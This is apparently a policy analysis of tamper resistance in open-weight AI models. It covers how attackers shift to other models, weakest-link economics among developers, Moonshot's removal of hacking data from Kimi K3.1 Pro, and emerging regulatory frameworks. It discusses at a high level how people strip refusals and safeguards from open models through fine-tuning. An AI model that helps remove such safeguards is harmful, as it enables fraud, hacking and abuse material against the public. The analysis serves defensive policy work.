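Criminals who make sexual images of children more clearly prefer open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material. Hosted services can refuse these requests and report the users, so offenders have good reason to run a model themselves.

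Evidence from 2026 suggests that less specialized criminals are influenced mainly by convenience. Hughes and colleagues found that most forum users had adopted mainstream AI products, and the group blamed for the first break-in at Fireworks AI wanted login credentials to resell. Neither finding suggests that many criminals compare models carefully or would go to much trouble to tamper with one.

Bengio and colleagues say that scams, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe they are. Data on whether attackers switch routes is even harder to collect, because researchers have to know what the same people used before.

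Now that Moonshot has reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, researchers could check whether people on criminal forums stay with the earlier K3, move to a rival such as GLM-5.3, or lose interest. That would measure displacement more directly than any comparison with hijacking.

### Four kinds of attacker

According to the police guide, three things predict displacement: how motivated offenders are, how many alternatives they know, and how close the nearest alternative is. Applying these to AI gives a rough classification made up of informed guesses, based on evidence from other fields and a few studies of AI misuse.

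| Attacker | Readiness to switch | Likely effect of tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | Low | Delays some, deters a few |
| Skilled individual | High if another open model is nearly as good | Displaces most |
| Organized group | Low while the current tool works, high once it fails | Delays upgrades, then displaces |
| State | High, with several routes already available | Nothing, or a cost it can afford |

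Tamper resistance affects casual attackers only by delaying the first altered copy that someone else shares. Some will lose interest in the meantime. Others will find one of the thousands of altered models already on Hugging Face, though the gas figures suggest that fewer will do so than a purely economic model predicts.

Some skilled individuals remove refusals from models as a hobby. If they can't alter one model, they will probably alter another, because the same skills apply and other models are easy to download. Resistance to tampering then changes which altered models casual users can get. If the best open models are resistant and the second-best are not, casual users will mostly find altered copies of the second-best.

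Organized groups care more about their goal than about the tool they use. According to the police guide, offenders who want money are likely to look for other crimes that pay about as well. A fraud service can keep using its old model, so making a newer one harder to tamper with mostly delays an upgrade. The hijacking evidence suggests that terrorist groups would switch to other methods quickly and almost completely. If they gave up on AI help with a biological weapon, they might well use a conventional one.

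Tamper resistance matters to a state only if it has no equally good model of its own. Even then, it mainly delays the state while its engineers undo the defense, which could take days or months.

### When switching still helps defenders

Displacement can reduce harm even if every attacker switches. Consider only the attackers whom resistance stops from tampering. Let s be the share of them who switch to a substitute, and let q be the harm each does with it, as a fraction of what they would have done with the tampered model. The share of the harm that resistance prevents is:

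harm prevented = 1 − s × q

| Case (q values are invented) | s | q | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few switch, as with domestic gas | 0.21 | 1 | 79% |
| All switch to a much weaker model | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| All switch to an equal model | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| All switch to something worse for society | 1 | 1.2 | Harm rises by 20% |

Attackers who switch to a weaker model lose the most capability in computer security, where the gap between models is wide. They lose little in fraud, where a weaker model works almost as well.

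Moving attackers to a hosted service exposes them to monitoring. Stigler gives a formula for the chance that an offender is caught at least once in n offenses:

chance of being caught = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a service notices 1% of an attacker's sessions, the attacker's chance of being caught at least once is about 10% after ten sessions, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. Stigler notes that this rising chance gives criminals a strong incentive to make a few large attempts instead of many small ones.

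Switching routes also takes attackers time, and how much the delay helps defenders depends on what they can do with it. A few weeks can be enough for most users to install a software update. Preparing for a new pathogen takes much longer, but a delay of a year or two might help if governments used it to stockpile protective equipment or improve disease surveillance.

The last row of the table describes what Sandler thinks happened after the embassy fortifications. Something similar could happen with AI if resistance drove people from a model that refuses some requests to an altered one that refuses none. A person looking for help with a minor fraud would then have a tool that also helps with more serious crimes. Developers can't easily prevent this, but the risk is a reason to concentrate resistance on the most dangerous capabilities.

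If a measure affects every route, attackers can't avoid it by switching. Sandler considers policies that reduce terrorists' resources particularly effective because they should reduce all kinds of attack at once. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control the things an attacker needs regardless of which model they use. A company that screens synthetic DNA orders can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer used a tampered open model, a jailbroken hosted model or no AI at all.

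## Why resistance depends on what other developers release

A developer can make its own model hard to tamper with, but it can't control what its competitors release. Henderson and colleagues said that restrictions on access work only if every developer able to train a similarly capable model agrees on how to release such models. Tamper resistance has the same limitation, because attackers can switch to any equally capable model that lacks it.

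### The weakest link

Economists have studied this as a problem of public goods, which benefit everyone, whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguishes public goods by how contributions combine. Contributions usually add up, as when many people pay into one fund. The amount everyone gets is set by the smallest contribution for a weakest-link good and by the largest for a best-shot good.

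Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* examines in detail Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods the whole island once it gets over the lowest dyke. Anyone who builds higher than that wastes the extra money.

Suppose five developers have each released an equally capable open-weight model. Tampering costs $200 for an unprotected model and $50,000 for a strongly resistant one, and attackers have no cheaper substitute.

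| What the five developers do | Attacker's lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody adds resistance | $200 |
| Four add strong resistance | $200 |
| Four add strong resistance and one adds weak resistance | $1,000 |
| All five add strong resistance | $50,000 |

If only four of the five models are resistant, an attacker can download the fifth and pay the same $200 as before. The four developers' spending then protects only against attackers who don't know about the fifth model. If two of the five models lack resistance, each of their developers can truthfully say that adding it alone would not raise the attacker's cost.

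The more companies can build capable models, the less likely it is that all of those models will resist tampering. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of making its model resistant, the chance that all of them do so is 59% with five developers, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* reaches a similar conclusion about computer systems that are only as secure as their least careful participant. Such systems become less reliable as participants join, because the participant with the least to gain for the effort determines how secure the whole system is.

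Brooks argues that the island is a poor example, because an islander can build a dyke around their own land. On a square island split equally between two owners, that dyke would be 50% longer than the owner's share of the coastal one, but it would work whatever the neighbor did. Defenders against AI misuse sometimes have a similar option. A company can fix the flaws in its own software, which helps it whichever models are public. Screening DNA orders depends more on what others do, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another.

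### What a lead is worth

In practice, models differ in ability and come out at different times. If resistant models withstand all tampering and attackers can easily remove the safeguards from every other model, the most capable model attackers can get without safeguards is the best non-resistant model released so far. That maximum never falls, because nobody can recall released weights.

The table uses invented scores for five models to compare what attackers can get with and without tamper resistance in model B, the leader when it is released.

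| Month | New model | Score | Attackers' level, no resistance | Attackers' level, only B resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | B | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 | C | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| 9 | D | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 12 | E | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Resistance in model B reduces the ability available to attackers by 10 points for three months and by 5 points for the next three. From month 9 it makes no difference, because the unprotected model D is better.

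Making only model C resistant would achieve nothing, because the stronger model B is already public. If B were resistant too, attackers would stay at 50 until month 9.

The benefit is easier to measure if harm begins at a particular level of ability. This table shows when attackers reach several possible levels.

| Level at which harm begins | Reached without resistance | Reached if only B is resistant | Delay |
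|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Month 0 | Month 0 | None |
| 52 | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| 58 | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months |
| 65 | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |

If attackers above that level would do $10 million of harm a month, a six-month delay prevents $60 million of harm, or more if defenders use the time well. But the length of the delay depends on what competitors release, so B's developer can't know it in advance. If model D had come out in month 4, the delay would have been one month at most.

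Tamper resistance would probably have delayed attackers only briefly in 2026. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in the summer, the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but by October Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model for hacking. Even perfect resistance in Kimi K3 would therefore have kept its greater hacking ability from attackers for about three months at most.

The figures for general ability are similar. Closed models took 84 days to go from the level of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, to the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Amazon improves at the same pace, a tamper-resistant Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep its lead over Amazon's models for about three months, or less if it had a closer competitor.

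Open models can also acquire new skills quickly. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, at the end of 2025, and closed models then began to score above 0%. Irregular tested Kimi K3 and found it substantially more reliable on long hacking tasks than the open models it had evaluated before.

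Three months can still be useful in computer security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage, and urges them to find and fix weaknesses before hacking ability becomes widely available. Tamper resistance in a leading open model could lengthen that period, but filtering out hacking skill also denies that skill to defenders. Giving them early access to an unfiltered model would avoid that problem.

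Older releases limit what even a universal agreement could achieve. If every developer in the example made its new models resistant to tampering after month 12, attackers would still have model E, with its score of 70. The agreement would provide no protection at first, then more each month as new models surpassed model E. The Decoder reports that AISI has warned that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

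### Who pays and who benefits

The developer bears the downsides of making a model resist tampering. The extra computing can be small, but filtering the training data also removes harmless text, and some defenses make the model worse at unrelated tasks.

The biggest drawback of tamper resistance may be that it limits customers' freedom to adapt the model, which is a main reason for choosing open weights. A vaccine company that can't fine-tune a resistant model on virology papers may switch to a competitor's model, and it would have many to choose from. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures that Hall cites.

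Most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise suffer from misuse, and few of them are the developer's customers. Whether developers act anyway depends on how much of the benefit reaches them and how much they trust one another. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which each of two players pays 1 to contribute and receives 2 if both do. A player who contributes gains 1 if the other also contributes and loses 1 otherwise. Neither can profit by leaving the work to the other, because the benefit requires both to contribute.

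Suppose resistance costs each of five developers $1 million, and each avoids $2 million in lawsuits and damage to its reputation only if all five models are resistant. Adding resistance pays for a developer only if the chance that the other four will all add it is above 50%, which requires about 84% confidence in each. With twenty developers, it requires about 96% confidence in each.

There is some reason for optimism. Hirshleifer argued that voluntary contributions come closer to the ideal for weakest-link goods than for goods where contributions simply add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and, as it predicted, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule.

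Trust doesn't help, however, if one developer gains too little from resistance. Suppose resistance in all five models would prevent $100 million of harm, but the fifth developer's share of the benefit is only $500,000. That developer won't spend $1 million on resistance, so the other four have no reason to spend anything. The $100 million of harm is then not prevented, even though preventing it would cost $5 million in total.

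Paying the fifth developer slightly more than $500,000 would change its decision, but outsiders may not know which developer to pay or how much. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that when participants' costs are private, even the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is inefficient.

Inventing a good way to resist tampering is a best-shot good, because one team's success can serve every developer. Hirshleifer expected undersupply to be worst for goods of this type. Public money may therefore achieve more when spent on research into tamper resistance than on any single developer's use of it.

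### Whether to move first

A developer that releases a tamper-resistant model first can remove its competitors' fear of acting alone, but it can't persuade a competitor that would gain too little from resistance. In Varian's model of the weakest-link game, when participants act in turn and can see what the others have done, the only outcome is that everyone provides the highest level of effort that the least willing participant will accept.

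The first developer to build tamper resistance into a large model could also show that it works at that scale. Developers reported no training for tamper resistance in any of the ten popular 2025 models that Casper and colleagues examined. Legislators are unlikely to require something that no one has shown to work in a large model. A published example, with its costs and effects on quality, would give them a standard to copy and customers something to ask other developers for.

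Open developers have their own reason to want such an example. Henderson and colleagues warned that if people regularly adapt open models for harm, regulators could restrict access to them. A company whose business depends on open release could lose far more from those restrictions than it would spend on making its models resist tampering.

The case against moving first is that the developer pays for tamper resistance while its competitors wait, and may lose some customers. Waiting also lets a developer use better methods. Attackers can study an early method for as long as they like, and if it fails publicly, other developers may be harder to convince. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also warns that the usual tests can lead reviewers to overestimate how durable such defenses are.

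Whether a developer adopts a defense before its competitors do probably depends on the defense. Data filtering is cheap and barely affects general performance, so a developer risks little by going first. A defense that makes the model noticeably worse or blocks legitimate fine-tuning could drive away many customers, so the developer has a much stronger reason to wait for competitors to commit.

### Rules that refer to competitors

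Some developers' safety policies take account of what other companies release. In its 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for doing so:

- It would first confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
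- It would check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause resembles a response in Varian's model, in which a participant who sees a less careful neighbor reduces their own effort to the same level, but OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The stronger safeguards help with a hosted model, because an attacker still has to get past its filters and monitoring. For an open-weight model, safeguards stronger than those of an equally capable competitor would protect very little.

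OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for computer security.

Meta's judgment that releasing its programming model would add little risk also depended on what competitors had already released.

### Moonshot's reduction in hacking ability

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it described its aim for open-weight releases in relation to the rest of the industry. The company said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne.

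The model became better at hacking as Moonshot trained it further, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. The company removed both and kept ordinary programming.

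Moonshot then tested how well versions with and without the removal could build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version that had kept the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%, which doubled the failure rate. The released version's score is still high, and it remains substantially better at this than Kimi K3.

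The test also measured the model only as Moonshot released it. An attacker could try to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning the model on security tasks. The scores don't show how much that would cost, so the reduction is not evidence of tamper resistance.

The removal also covers only what Moonshot added after Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further training, and Kimi K3's weights were already public. Attackers can start from Kimi K3 or use GLM-5.3 instead, so the lost 9.5 points matter only if those models are worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been.

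Moonshot justifies releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that it trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. But most users can't use the full hacking ability of a hosted model like Fable 5, so an open model can give an attacker new abilities even if it is less capable than the best closed models.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are now available, so outside researchers can test the released model. They can't repeat the full comparison without the version that kept the security data. Maier suggests that other developers could report similar comparisons, which would make it easier to see which models are the weakest link.

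### Rules that could cover every developer

A legal standard could replace trust. For weakest-link goods, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and only those who fall below it pay for the losses others suffer. Everyone then also knows which level to aim for. Applied to open models, the rule would make a developer liable for misuse of a model that was too easy to tamper with. But it would have to bind every developer able to release a comparable model, and courts would need a reliable way to measure resistance to tampering.

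The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial step in this direction. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the code covers open models that pose systemic risk. Providers of these models have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but they don't have to meet a minimum level of tamper resistance.

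The code also treats someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk as the provider of the new version. A person who publishes a tampered copy could therefore take on a provider's duties, but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to carry them out. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit the code and California's frontier AI law.

The November 2026 framework itself, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts models into three zones:

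- Green: the risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages or restricts access, for example to vetted researchers.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

A model could qualify for the green zone because it isn't very capable or because its safeguards survive tampering. The framework rates data filtering as more reliable than refusals or unlearning. It also considers marginal risk, which is reasonable for a single model but gives developers little reason to add tamper resistance when a competitor hasn't.

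The framework is voluntary. Its most promising feature may be that Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, helped write it, since Z.ai's GLM models are among those most likely to be the easiest to misuse.

Any common standard would also need support from both China and the United States. Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. His argument is strongest for American models that are less capable than Chinese ones. Ergo, an American model, is less capable than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on general tests. Making Ergo resistant to tampering would therefore do little to prevent misuse unless Kimi K3.1 Pro were resistant too, except by attackers who can run only Ergo.

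Hall wrote shortly before the September 2026 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, where AI safety was likely to be on the agenda. Axios reported afterwards that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but the agreement doesn't seem to have included any commitment on open weights.

China may also act alone. In October its government proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. If publishing weights counts as exporting them, these rules could apply to Moonshot, Z.ai and several other leading open-weight developers.
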